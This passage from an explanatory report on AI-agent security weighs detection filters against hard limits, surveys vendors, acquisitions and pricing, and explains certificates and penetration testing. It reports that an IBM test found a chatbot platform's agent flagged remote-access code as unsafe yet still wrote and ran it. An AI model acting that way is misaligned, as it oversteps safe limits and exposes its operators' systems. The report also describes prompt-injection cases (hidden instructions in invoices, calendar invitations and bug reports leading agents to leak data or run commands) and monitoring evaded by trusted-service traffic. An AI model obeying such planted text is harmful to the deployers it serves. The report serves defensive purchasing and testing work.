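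Correlated errors also make a second filter less useful. Two filters that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss only one in 10,000 if their errors were independent. But if the second filter misses half of what gets past the first, the pair will miss one in 200. Such overlap is likely when both filters were trained on the same collection of old attacks.

An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than any of these calculations suggest. But the defender can also learn from failed attacks. If 198 of 200 attacks set off the filter, a security team that reviews its alerts has a good chance of noticing the campaign before it succeeds.

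### Why most alerts are false

People tend to leave alerts unread because most are false alarms, even when the filter is good. Suppose a company receives 100,000 documents, 10 of them malicious, and its filter detects 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless documents. The filter would raise about 510 alerts, and about 500 of them would be false.

| | Documents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | about 10 |
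| Harmless | 99,990 | about 500 |
| Total | 100,000 | about 510 |

About 10 of the 510 alerts, or 2%, are real. Checking them all at five minutes each would take more than 42 hours, and most people would stop reading carefully after 50 false alarms in a row.

Cisco reports that its security tools produced 179 incidents at a conference it held in Europe in February 2026. An AI agent dismissed 176 as false alarms and escalated the other three, also about 2%, as suspicious. The alerts were about network traffic, not AI agents, and the figures are Cisco's own, but anyone looking for rare events has the same problem with false alarms.

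Reducing false alarms would help far more than improving detection, because the filter already catches nearly all the attacks. If it wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless documents, there would be about 10 false alerts, and half of all alerts would be real.

The company could also check a smaller, riskier group of documents. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 invoices ask for payment into a new bank account, and 8 of the 10 malicious ones are among them. The same filter would produce about 8 true alerts and 1 false one. But with only 200 invoices to check, a clerk could phone every supplier instead of using the filter.

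The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. If it holds a flagged invoice for a day until a clerk can look at it, wrongly delaying 500 invoices out of 100,000 may be acceptable. Automatically blocking a hospital's order for urgent supplies would be more serious.

### Is detection worth having?

Some security specialists regard detection as a useful layer of defence, while others trust only limits outside the model, such as permission rules or designs like CaMeL. The two positions partly overlap. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell models, says that classifiers can reduce attackers' success rates and that fixed limits alone may not leave an agent useful enough. But it also says that robust security shouldn't depend on detection alone, and it recommends limits that no text given to the agent can override.

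Sceptics argue that attackers can keep trying until a classifier makes a mistake. A classifier that is right 99 times may be wrong the next time, whereas a rule against paying into unknown accounts applies however many times an attacker tries. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence can't count as robust if it fails against any of their adaptive attacks, and none of the 12 they tested met that standard. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that better training won't be enough by itself, because attacks transfer between models.

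Supporters of detection can reply that a limit only works if someone can write it down. A rule about bank accounts is easy to write, but defining which sentences an agent may include in a reply to a customer is much harder. Strict limits can also make an agent almost useless, as Progent did on open-ended tasks. And a limit doesn't necessarily alert anyone to an attack in progress.

The choice depends mostly on how much harm a successful attack would do. Suppose attackers make 200 attempts a year on each of two agents, and a filter stops 99% of them, so two succeed against each agent. One agent sorts customers' emails by topic, and each successful attack costs $20 to fix. The other is the invoice agent with a $50,000 daily cap and no rule about bank accounts, and the thief takes the full amount each time. The yearly loss is $40 for the sorting agent and $100,000 for the invoice agent.

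When an agent could do serious harm, the evidence supports relying on limits outside the model and treating detection as an extra. The invoice agent should pay only into accounts on file, even if its filter has a perfect test score. The filter can still warn of attacks and catch some that the limits don't cover, such as an attempt to make the agent reveal a supplier's prices. If nobody can write a workable limit, a person should approve the agent's important actions or the company should give it less access, because a better filter isn't enough.

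For low-harm work, the model's own resistance to attacks and perhaps a cheap classifier are probably adequate. The filter on the email-sorting agent saves at most $3,960 a year, so it would not be worth $10,000. That calculation applies only if the agent just sorts emails, and the deployer should redo it if someone lets the agent send replies.

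## Choosing between security products and the companies that sell them

Once a deployer has worked out which protections its agents need, it must decide which of them to buy and from whom. A public catalogue that Zeltser maintains with Sounil Yu lists 239 products for defending AI systems. Palo Alto Networks' *What’s shaping the AI agent security market in 2026* says that almost every security vendor now claims to have a solution for agents, though Palo Alto Networks is itself a security vendor and has an interest in how buyers see the market.

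It is more useful to compare products by what each would give the deployer that it doesn't already have than by their names, because sellers use words like "platform" for quite different things.

### What each kind of product does, and what it misses

| Product | What the buyer gets | Some current sellers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and configuration checks | A list of agents, with their tools and permissions | Zenity, CrowdStrike, Microsoft | Agents that leave no trace in the systems it reads |
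| Agent identity | Separate accounts, short-lived credentials, rules on access | Okta, Ping Identity, Cisco (through Astrix) | Whether anyone wanted a permitted action |
| Gateways and guardrails | Checks on text and tool calls as they pass | F5, Amazon, Check Point (through Lakera) | Traffic that takes another route, and often the purpose of the job |
| Testing | Simulated attacks, usually before launch | Dreadnode, Virtue AI | Attacks that nobody tried, and later changes to the agent |
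| Monitoring | A record of what agents did, with alerts | Fiddler, CrowdStrike, Cisco | Steps that nobody logged |
| Controls built into an agent platform | Some of everything above | Microsoft, Amazon, Google | Much of what happens on other platforms |

According to *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (Deutscher, 2026), Zenity's discovery software maps the agents on a company's network, records each one's settings, tools and data, and flags permissions that are broader than the job requires. It would probably flag the invoice agent if someone gave it access to payroll. But a thief would use the agent's permission to pay suppliers, which it is supposed to have.

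An identity product could have recorded which clerk the invoice agent was working for when it paid the $4,800. That record would have helped an investigator, but it wouldn't have stopped the payment.

Testing can find problems before they cause harm. Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, reports that Dreadnode attacks its customers' agents with more than 100 techniques, looks for weaknesses in the MCP servers that supply their tools, and ranks its findings by severity. But the results describe the agent as it was on the day of the test. Kerravala (2026), in *Fortinet’s Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation*, points out that a new model version, connector or data source can change the risk. The invoice agent's connector could change the week after a test, so the deployer should ask whether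 the price covers repeat tests.

Many products fit more than one row. Fiddler tests agents before launch, helps developers find the step that went wrong, and filters harmful text in production. Fiddler says the filtering adds less than 80 milliseconds to each request. Zeltser's catalogue divides AI systems into eight kinds of asset and security work into six kinds of activity, which makes 48 combinations. Only 16 of the 239 products cover just one combination. Two products may therefore overlap heavily, and a deployer that buys both could easily pay twice for the same check.

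The products are also concentrated in a few areas. Almost half protect the data an AI system handles while it runs, such as prompts, retrieved documents and memory. More than a quarter of the 48 combinations have no product. Only nine products help a customer respond to an attack, and two help with recovery. Zeltser and Yu searched specifically for more response and recovery products and mostly found announcements, promised features, and general recovery tools with an AI label.

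Their explanation is that response and recovery depend more on people than on technology. That seems right for the invoice agent. Software can block further payments, but someone has to phone the bank about a payment already made, and the deployer can't expect a product to replace planning for that.

### How the start-ups ended up inside bigger companies

Several names in the table belonged to independent companies until recently. In the 18 months before autumn 2025, eight large vendors spent more than $2 billion buying start-ups that protect AI systems, according to *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* by Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers.

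| Buyer | Start-up | Price | What the buyer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million | A new line of AI security products |
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | About $500 million | Checks on models |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million | Control over AI use in its network service |
| Check Point | Lakera | About $300 million | Run-time guardrails for models and agents |
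| CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million | Detection of attacks on AI |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | About $250 million | Monitoring of how staff use AI |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | Guardrails around models |
| Tenable | Apex Security | About $105 million | A way to find weaknesses in AI systems |

Forrester thinks the buyers wanted to get skilled staff and early customers quickly, and above all didn't want to be the only big vendor with nothing to offer on AI. The founders also had reasons to sell. When F5 announced its purchase of CalypsoAI in September 2025, the start-up had raised just over $40 million from investors since 2018, and the price was about four times that.

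In 2026, acquirers turned to companies that secure agents. Cisco bought Astrix, 1Password bought Apono and Check Point pursued Cyata. Jonathan Care of the analyst firm KuppingerCole told Zorz (2026), in *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, that all three deals were meant to add identity security for agents and other software to larger products. On 17 August, the network security company Fortinet announced that it would buy Virtue AI, which tests agents automatically and protects them while they run.

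On November 3rd CrowdStrike, best known for software that protects laptops and servers, said it would buy Fiddler and Dreadnode. The *Wall Street Journal* put the total price at $495 million, about four-fifths of it for Fiddler. Also in November, CrowdStrike introduced an "AI Kill Switch", which lets an administrator shut down an agent, cut off its network access and stop it from restarting.

On 23 November, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler for about $43.9 billion in shares. Zscaler controls which systems a user or program may connect to. CrowdStrike plans to combine its record of what happens on a device with Zscaler's record of network connections, and to sell both sets of products under one contract (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*). If regulators and Zscaler's shareholders approve, the purchase should close between August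 2027 and January 2028.

The chief executives of CrowdStrike and Zscaler both gave AI agents as a reason for CrowdStrike's deal to acquire Zscaler. Their example, in CRN's *5 Things To Know On CrowdStrike’s ‘Watershed’ Zscaler Acquisition Deal* (2026), is an agent that sends sensitive data from a laptop to an unauthorised model. CrowdStrike's software would detect the activity on the laptop, Zscaler's would track where the data was going, and one command would stop both.

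The accounts assistant's hidden agent might do something similar, so the combination could help against unapproved agents. It would help much less with the approved invoice agent, which runs on machines the deployer doesn't control.

The $43.9 billion is also a poor guide to what agent security is worth, because it is the price of a whole network security business. Much less money goes directly into AI security. Zeltser cites a three-year analysis by Mike Privette, in which AI security of every kind accounted for 9% of cybersecurity funding deals and 3% of the dollars. Total cybersecurity funding rose by about 50% in the third quarter of 2026 while the number of deals fell, so more money went to fewer companies. Even so, Care cites a count of 62 early-stage rounds that raised a total of $1.16 billion. New start-ups will keep appearing, and large vendors will probably keep buying them.

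### Why F5 wants Zenity

F5 sells equipment and software that manage the traffic between users, applications and the interfaces through which programs call one another. On 3 December 2026 it said it would buy Zenity for about $700 million. (Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026) gives a higher price, but $700 million is the companies' own figure.)

F5's case for the purchase starts with a calendar invitation that contains a hidden instruction. An agent reads the invitation, follows the instruction, and exposes files and passwords in whatever systems it can reach. Each request it makes is valid. A traffic filter can block any of those requests, but it cannot detect that they are unrelated to the agent's job.

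Zenity has the opposite problem. Its software builds a profile of each agent's purpose and normal behavior, which gives it a better basis for judging whether a request is out of place. But it enforces its decisions through connections to the agent platforms, and Otto (2026) notes in *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* that this works only as far as each platform allows. If the second company's platform let outside software read its logs but not block a tool call, Zenity could raise an alert about the invoice agent's payment but not stop it.

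F5 therefore plans to combine the two. F5's filter would use Zenity's information about each agent to recognise normal behaviour, and F5's traffic data would help train Zenity's models. The filter could then hold a suspicious payment request before it reaches the accounting system, even if the agent platform allows it, as long as the request passes through F5.

The reasoning is sound, and it fits Tallam's argument that the danger lies in sequences of permitted steps. How much "context" would help depends on what it includes. If it includes only the invoice agent's purpose, the product might stop the subscription renewal, but it wouldn't stop the $4,800 payment, because the agent is meant to pay invoices against open orders. To catch that payment, the product would also need the supplier's real account number, which the accounting system already has and could check without the product.

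F5 quickly changed its account of its own products. In June 2026 it bought a start-up called SurePath AI and launched a platform, promising "continuous control over every model, agent, and API" in a statement carried by IT Brief New Zealand. Six months later, its chief product officer wrote that inspecting traffic was "no longer sufficient". The later statement is more believable, and it implies that customers who bought the platform in June got less control than the announcement suggested.

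The deal should close by April 2027, and integration will take longer, so anyone who signs a contract this winter is buying two separate products that F5 plans to connect later. F5 expects Zenity to add about $20 million to its revenue in the current financial year, which is very little compared with the price of the deal, and it has lowered its profit forecast to account for the engineering costs.

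### Will agent security last as a separate product?

Care helped define the market for fraud-detection software when he worked at the research firm Gartner, and he thinks agent security is developing in the same way. Fraud was not clearly the responsibility of the payments, risk or IT team, and none of them had a budget for it. Vendors sold partial solutions, such as software that recognised a customer's device or rules for flagging suspicious purchases. Fraud detection became an established market when buyers wanted one product that combined these checks and decided whether to approve each payment as it was made.

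By analogy, he expects the lasting product to be the one that decides at run time what an agent may do, taking into account the person it is acting for. He expects other products to become features of larger ones, with most configuration checking going into cloud and data security products, and prompt-injection detection going into gateways and the model providers' own guardrails. He says standalone prompt-injection detection is "on borrowed time".

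The forecast about detection already looks accurate. Check Point bought Lakera and F5 bought CalypsoAI, both for their guardrails, and Google includes a text-screening service, Model Armor, in its cloud. A filter that persistent attackers can get past is also easier to sell as one feature among many than as a separate product.

The forecast about run-time decisions is less certain. A bank usually learns which payments were fraudulent from customers' complaints, and it can use them to improve its software. A company may never learn that an agent disclosed a price it should have kept private, so the vendor of a product that judges agents' actions will have less data for improving it. Care's employer, KuppingerCole, also does commissioned work for vendors. Ping Identity (2026), which sells identity software, paid it for a report on how to govern agents at run time, which Care expects to survive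 as a product. He isn't a disinterested observer, though this doesn't make him wrong, and he also predicts that products other vendors sell will disappear.

Others doubt that companies need a new kind of product. Hale (2026), in *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition*, argues that they should adapt what they already know by giving agents their own identities, controls and lines of accountability. The market's early history gives this view some support. The consultancy Wavestone's *The AI security market is entering a new phase* (2025) found that the first products for securing agents came from existing vendors adding features rather than from new companies.

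Identity vendors and some analysts disagree. Radosz (2026), an executive at the identity software vendor SecureAuth, argues in *Agentic AI Demands a New Approach to Identity and Access Management* that existing access software can't handle the number of agents, their speed, or the fine distinctions they require. *Emerging Agentic Identity Access Platforms (AIAP)*, by the security analyst firm SACR, proposes a new category of products that would find and register agents, work out what each request is meant to achieve, issue credentials for that task alone, and watch the agent until it finishes.

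The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Care's lasting product controls who may do what, and on whose behalf, which is roughly what access software has always done. Most of the limits that protect the invoice agent are also ordinary, such as a separate account, a spending cap and payment only against an open order, and accountants used the last two before computers.

Access software doesn't deal with prompt injection, though, and fixed limits are hard to write for open-ended work. Existing products are probably enough for a deployer whose agents do narrow, repetitive work, but a deployer with many agents doing open-ended work has more reason to consider the newer products.

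A long contract for a product that only detects prompt injection looks like a bad purchase, whoever turns out to be right, because the deployer's gateway may include the same feature a year later at no extra charge.

### What it costs

Microsoft and Amazon both publish prices, and they charge in very different ways.

Agent 365, Microsoft's product for listing, managing and protecting agents, became generally available in May (Microsoft, 2026). It costs $15 per user per month, however many agents each user has. It is also part of Microsoft 365 E7, a bundle at $99 per user per month that includes office software, security tools and the Copilot assistant.

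Microsoft gives all its cloud customers some features at no extra charge, including agent identities, a registry of agents, and the ability to block or delete an agent. Threat detection, controls on tools and protection against data leaks require the paid licence. Audit logs appear on both the free and paid lists, so a buyer who depends on them should get a written answer about which logs are free.

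AgentCore, the agent platform from Amazon's cloud business AWS, has a gateway that checks each tool call against the customer's rules before letting it through. AWS charges by the request and, according to its *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing*, has no minimum fee. In March 2026, Serverworks' *AgentCore Gateway + Policy の料金を整理する*, a Japanese guide to these charges, put the prices at $5 per million tool calls and $25 per million checks against the rules.

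For an illustrative estimate, suppose ten people use, own or supervise the invoice agent. It handles 40 invoices a day for 250 working days, or 10,000 a year, and makes four tool calls for each.

| Option | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 365 on its own | 10 users × $15 × 12 months | $1,800 |
| Microsoft 365 E7 | 10 users × $99 × 12 months | $11,880 |
| AWS gateway and rule checks | 40,000 calls × $30 per million | $1.20 |

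The AWS figure is $1.20 a year. A single Agent 365 licence costs $180 a year, which would pay for AWS to check six million tool calls, or 150 years of the invoice agent's calls. But the products aren't equivalent. Agent 365 includes threat detection and an inventory of agents, while the AWS charge covers only the gateway and the rules, not the model, the servers or the logs. The deployer would also have to send the agent's tool calls through Amazon's gateway.

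The $1,800 is also based on all ten people already having Microsoft 365 E5, an expensive licence. Microsoft requires enterprise customers to have either E5 or a combination of two of its security suites before they can buy Agent 365. A team without E5 can meet this requirement by buying the E7 bundle, and the extra cost is then $11,880 minus whatever the company pays for the licences that E7 replaces.

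Staff time will probably cost more than either product, so comparing published prices alone would leave out most of the bill. At an illustrative $75 an hour, spending 40 hours writing and testing the rules and two hours a month reviewing them would add $4,800 in the first year. The total would be about $4,801 with AWS and $6,600 with Agent 365.

A deployer usually buys an independent product in addition to its platform, so the calculation is different. In an invented example, the product costs $25,000 a year, and the invoice agent has expected losses of $10,000 a year even with the limits in the accounting system. If the product prevents half of those losses, it saves $5,000 and isn't worth buying for that agent alone. With five similar agents under the same contract it would break even, and with twenty it would save $100,000 before paying for the product. An independent product therefore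 makes most sense for a company with many agents, as long as the price doesn't rise with each one.

The unit of charging also affects how people behave. A charge per agent would give staff a reason to leave agents off the register, and a deployer would pay more for splitting the invoice work among three agents with narrower permissions. Microsoft's charge per user avoids both problems, but anyone who benefits from the paid features needs a licence, and Microsoft concedes that customers have limited means of seeing who interacts with which agents. A company could therefore break the licence terms without realising it. A charge per request is simple to measure. A runaway agent would increase the bill, but at Amazon's prices hardly anyone would notice the increase.

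Any of these prices could change. Microsoft's licensing page says Agent 365 has no usage charges "yet". A buyer planning for three years should ask the seller to commit to both the price and the unit of billing.

### The platform's own controls, or someone else's

A platform company can put a check anywhere in its own software, which gives its controls an advantage over those of an outside seller, who has to work with whatever access the platform grants. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains that AgentCore's rules sit outside the agent's code, so a security team can change them without asking the developers.

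All three large platforms are also extending their controls beyond their own agents, but they can list outside agents more easily than they can restrict them. AWS lets customers register agents from any cloud or from their own servers, but its rules apply only to tool calls that go through its gateway. Microsoft can copy agents from other platforms into its registry, but warns that the paid features may vary with the type of agent. Google lets agents identify themselves to services on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, but *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this feature was still in preview in November 2026. A buyer should ask separately which agents a product can list, which it can monitor and which it can stop.

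An independent product may cover several platforms, which suits a company whose departments have chosen different ones, but it can do only what each platform allows. For the invoice agent, the deployer should ask the second company the question before talking to any security vendor, because the answer determines what every outside product can do.

Lock-in is the main drawback of relying on the platform. The E5 requirement means that a company can't add Agent 365 to a cheaper set of Microsoft licences. In an example on Microsoft's page, none of a company's 5,000 users on the cheaper E3 licence with Copilot can have Agent 365. Security then becomes a reason to buy more from the same supplier. Amazon's rules are easier to move to another supplier because they use Cedar, an open-source language, although the customer would still have to connect them to a different gateway. Independent products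 also create lock-in through their own rule formats and stored logs. The limits in the deployer's accounting system stay in place whichever platform it uses.

A company that sells both agents and tools to secure them also has a conflict of interest. It wants customers to use more agents, but its security tools would have to warn them about its own defaults. ServiceNow responded to AppOmni's report by updating its documentation. An independent vendor has a strong incentive to publicise such a risk, as AppOmni did.

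But independent vendors have an interest in alarming buyers, and their market figures reflect it. F5 reports that 88% of organisations have at least one operational or security challenge related to AI, a high figure that is unsurprising because almost any difficulty would count. Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map* shows 228 companies, including some that larger firms have bought, such as Prompt Security itself. The map helps buyers find sellers but is weak evidence of how many products work. Even Zeltser's independent catalogue records what products are supposed to cover, not how well they cover it.

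A deployer can get around some of this by running a trial. It could put a few hundred of its own past invoices, with some fake ones mixed in, through both the platform's tool and the independent one, and compare which fakes each tool stopped and how many genuine payments it held up.

Finally, a start-up may be bought before the customer's contract ends. More than one in ten products in Zeltser's catalogue already have a new owner. A purchase can be good for customers, because a large owner can afford better support and is less likely to go bankrupt. But a product that worked equally well with every platform may come to work best with its new owner's. CrowdStrike says other companies will still be able to build tools that work with its products, and that customers needn't buy only from CrowdStrike. It also says it wants to be "the operating system of security", so customers should ask for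 those assurances in writing.

Large vendors also change hands. A customer who signs a three-year contract with Zscaler today will probably have CrowdStrike as its supplier before the contract ends. Gonzales (2026), in *CrowdStrike Agrees to Buy Zscaler for $43.9 Billion*, asks what the deal will mean for renewals. Forrester advises customers of any company that has made such a purchase to ask it which features exist now, which are still to come, and whether it will sell them separately or only in a bundle.

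For the invoice agent alone, the second company's built-in controls and firm limits in the accounting system are probably enough, perhaps with a paid test before launch and after major changes. An independent product is much easier to justify once the deployer has a dozen agents on three platforms and nobody can list them all. The deployer should then start with discovery and monitoring, which are the easiest to replace if the seller disappears, and sign a one-year contract. The contract should let the deployer export its rules and logs in a usable format, and leave without penalty if the seller is acquired.

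## Checking that an agent is secure: tests, audits and certificates

A company that buys an agent, or a product to protect one, has to decide how much of the sales material to believe. The evidence for the claims in it, which security people call assurance, comes from tests, audits and certificates.

Tests, audits and certificates can show three different things. They can show that a supplier has a process for managing security, with written policies and staff who follow them. They can show that the controls in those policies exist and are switched on. Or they can show that the controls stop attacks on the deployer's own agent, with its own mailbox, connector and accounting system. Buyers easily mistake evidence of a good process for evidence that attacks will fail. All of the invoice agent's suppliers could have had good processes and had their controls switched on when the $4,800 went to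 a stranger.

| Instrument | Who examines what | How often | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An accredited body audits how a company manages AI | Every three years, with yearly checks | The company has a process |
| SOC 2 report | An independent accountant audits a company's information controls | Usually covers a stated past period | The controls existed and worked in that period |
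| STAR for AI | Suppliers describe their controls in a public registry, and some add outside certificates | Depends on the certificate | Which controls the supplier says it has |
| AIUC-1 | A start-up attacks one agent, and an approved auditor reviews its controls | Yearly audit, with tests at least every three months | That agent has controls, and they held up in those tests |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Nobody, because it is a list of common risks | Does not apply | Nothing by itself, but it helps in planning a test |
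| Penetration test | Hired specialists attack one system | Whenever someone pays for it | Which attacks worked on that system at that time |

### Certificates about the company

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. Auditors first review the documents and design of the management system, then look at how well it works in practice. The company seeking the certificate pays for the audit. KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, obtained a certificate in November 2025, according to CFO Dive.

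An auditor could correctly certify that the second company assesses the risks of every agent it launches, even if the auditor never sent the invoice agent a fake invoice.

SOC 2 reports examine controls in more detail. Licensed independent accountants assess the controls over an organisation's information systems using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), as Umesh explains in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (2026). A "Type II" report covers how the controls worked over a period, often several months, and is more useful than a "Type I" report, which covers their design on a single date.

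For the invoice agent, a SOC 2 report might show that the second company encrypts stored credentials and removes former employees' access. These controls matter because someone who stole the agent's credential might not need prompt injection. But Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* points out that SOC reports focus on IT controls and weren't designed to validate what an AI system does. This is correct, though Sensiba, an audit firm, benefits from the argument because it sells a different kind of AI report.

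The quality of SOC 2 audits also varies. The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's own magazine, reports that accountants have warned that a push for high-volume SOC work could reduce its quality and objectivity. The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria and taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) runs a public registry called STAR, where suppliers of cloud and AI services publish their security and privacy controls. STAR for AI uses the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. A listing may include an ISO 42001 certificate and, since June 2026, an AIUC-1 mark. The registry is a convenient place to start, but a buyer should check which parts of a listing a third party has verified.

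### AIUC-1, a certificate for one agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Fortune (2025) reported that it planned to provide insurance, audits and certificates for AI agents. Its AIUC-1 standard applies to one agent or product at a time. According to a reseller's listing, Cabahu's *axigetik*, the standard has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory controls and 65 optional ones. The requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society.

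*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the process from the point of view of Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC approved. The supplier chooses which agent to submit. AIUC looks for gaps in the controls and works with the supplier to close them. AIUC then attacks the agent to test for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and other failures. Finally, the auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. Most companies finish in four to eight weeks.

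Auditors must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs as well as policies, according to Sensiba, which became a fully accredited AIUC-1 assessor in November 2026. The certificate lasts 12 months, and the supplier must have the agent tested at least every three months to keep it, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

Holders of the AIUC-1 certificate include the coding companies Cursor and Lovable and the voice company ElevenLabs. KPMG obtained one in August for aIQ Capture, an agent-based platform it developed (KPMG, 2026). BlackLine, the holder whose business is closest to the invoice agent's work, says it is the first agent-based financial operations platform to be certified (Bramwell, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026). In October the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance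 (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026).

AIUC-1 comes closer than the other certificates to showing that attacks on an agent fail, but its main limitation is scope. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one and which tools and data flows to include. If the second company certified a demonstration agent with its own connector, the certificate would be weak evidence about the deployer's agent, which uses the third company's connector. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the results of the latest quarterly test.

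The amount of testing varies too. KPMG's platform underwent more than 900 technical tests, while Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports more than 5,000 simulated attacks. A buyer who sees only the mark on a website can't tell how much testing was done.

### What two penetration tests found

A penetration test is the most direct way to find out whether attacks work on a particular system. Specialists attack the system with the owner's permission and report how far they got. The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications is a good place to start when deciding what the test should cover. OWASP is a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. Its guidance on agents and language models covers risks such as prompt injection, misuse of tools, agents with more power than they need, data exposure and compromised suppliers. The Top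 10 has no auditor or pass mark, so a supplier that claims to "comply" with it may only have checked its own work.

In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM Research carried out on proprietary agent products in 2025. Most earlier research had looked at open-source agents. One might expect proprietary products to be safer because companies review their code more strictly.

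One was an assistant that reads software bug reports and proposes fixes. An outsider without permission to change the code could submit a report containing instructions that the agent could read but people couldn't see. A developer who asked the agent to look into the report would unknowingly trigger the attack. The testers could influence the agent's proposed fixes and run their own commands on the machine hosting it. From there they could reach stored copies of other code projects that used the assistant.

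The other product was a platform for building chatbot agents. It let users run code but did too little to contain it. Programs could contact any outside address and access sensitive files, and data from earlier sessions remained on the system. When the testers prompted the model to write code that would give them remote access, it flagged the code as potentially unsafe but still wrote and ran it.

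The bug-fixing team treated a developer's request as consent to anything the agent then did. It also had a list of permitted commands, but some of those could be used to run other commands. The hosting environment had logging and monitoring, but the monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service. An auditor using a checklist could have recorded human approval, command restrictions and monitoring as present, even though they would not have stopped the attacks.

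Eykholt and colleagues recommend sandboxing, finer access control, checks on inputs and outputs, and better logs of what the agent does. Two products are too few to show how common these weaknesses are. The researchers also reviewed the February 2026 design of OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant. It had many more layers of defence, but its main session still ran outside a sandbox by default, and its permission rules were so complicated that users could weaken them by accident.

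A test of the invoice agent should use the deployer's real configuration and a copy of the accounting system that can't move money. The testers could send invoices with hidden text, forged purchase orders and changed bank details. Giving them the code and settings speeds up the work, as it did for IBM's team, and a determined attacker might eventually work out much of the same information anyway.

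### What no failures in 300 tests means

Suppose the testers send the agent 300 attacks and none succeeds. That doesn't mean the agent never fails. If each attack has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. The highest failure rate still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes that chance 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

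If an agent's true failure rate were above 1%, it would pass 300 tests without a failure less than 5% of the time. When no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives about the highest failure rate that is plausible at 95% confidence.

| Independent tests with no failures | Failure rate that is still possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 900 | 0.33% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

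If one of the 300 test attacks had succeeded, the upper limit would rise to about 1.6%.

High reliability takes a lot of testing to demonstrate. The Technology Policy Institute's (2026) summary of submissions to the US government on agent security cites an argument from Princeton that critical infrastructure needs 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. Demonstrating 99.999% by testing would take about 300,000 independent tests without a failure.

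The attacks in a real test are rarely independent. If the 300 attacks were 30 small variations on each of 10 designs, and all the variations of a design succeeded or failed together, the testers would have tried only 10 independent attacks. The share of designs that succeed against the agent could then be as high as 26%.

CFO Dive reports that the 900-plus tests behind KPMG's result found no critical or major vulnerabilities. If every test had been an independent prompt injection and none had succeeded, the failure rate would probably be below 0.33%. But the tests also covered false answers, harmful content and other problems. If, say, only 150 were prompt injections, the limit would be about 2%. Some attacks may also have succeeded without being rated critical or major vulnerabilities. A buyer should ask the supplier how many distinct attacks of each kind were tried and how many succeeded.

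Fixed limits need a different kind of test. The accounting system should apply its $5,000 limit the same way every time, so there is little point in sending it 300 similar payments. Testers should instead try payments of $5,000.00 and $5,000.01, an account that isn't on file, the same purchase order twice, and two simultaneous requests. They should send these directly to the accounting system with the agent's credential, bypassing the model, because the model might decline to make a bad request and leave the limit untested.

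### Proof before the payment goes out

Most audits examine past events. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), an independent technical report from July, argues that this is too late for agents. Logs can show that an agent made an improper payment, but a business needs proof that the payment was under control before it took effect. Sure calls this "Prebind Assurance" because it comes before the action binds the business.

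CAGE-1 scores an agent on 12 dimensions: authority, policy enforcement, trust in retrieved information, memory, tool safety, planning, human oversight, audit records, handling of conflicts, behaviour on failure, readiness for operation, and business value. Scores run from 0 (uncontrolled) to 4 (enforced, monitored, recorded and replayable). Before an agent goes into production, it should score at least 3 on every high-risk dimension, meaning that software enforces the control at run time.

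The invoice agent's $5,000 limit would score 2 if it were documented but software didn't consistently enforce it. It would score 3 if the accounting system enforced it, and 4 if the system also recorded each refusal so that an auditor could replay the decision.

Sure's main example is a request to pay a registered vendor $75,000, when company policy requires extra approval above $50,000. The requester can create payment requests but can't approve this one. The agent can prepare the payment, but the system holds it and sends no instruction to the bank. The system then issues a receipt showing who asked, what authority they had, which version of the policy applied, which condition failed and what the system decided. After someone with authority approves the payment, the system runs the same request again and lets it through, and a new receipt links the two decisions.

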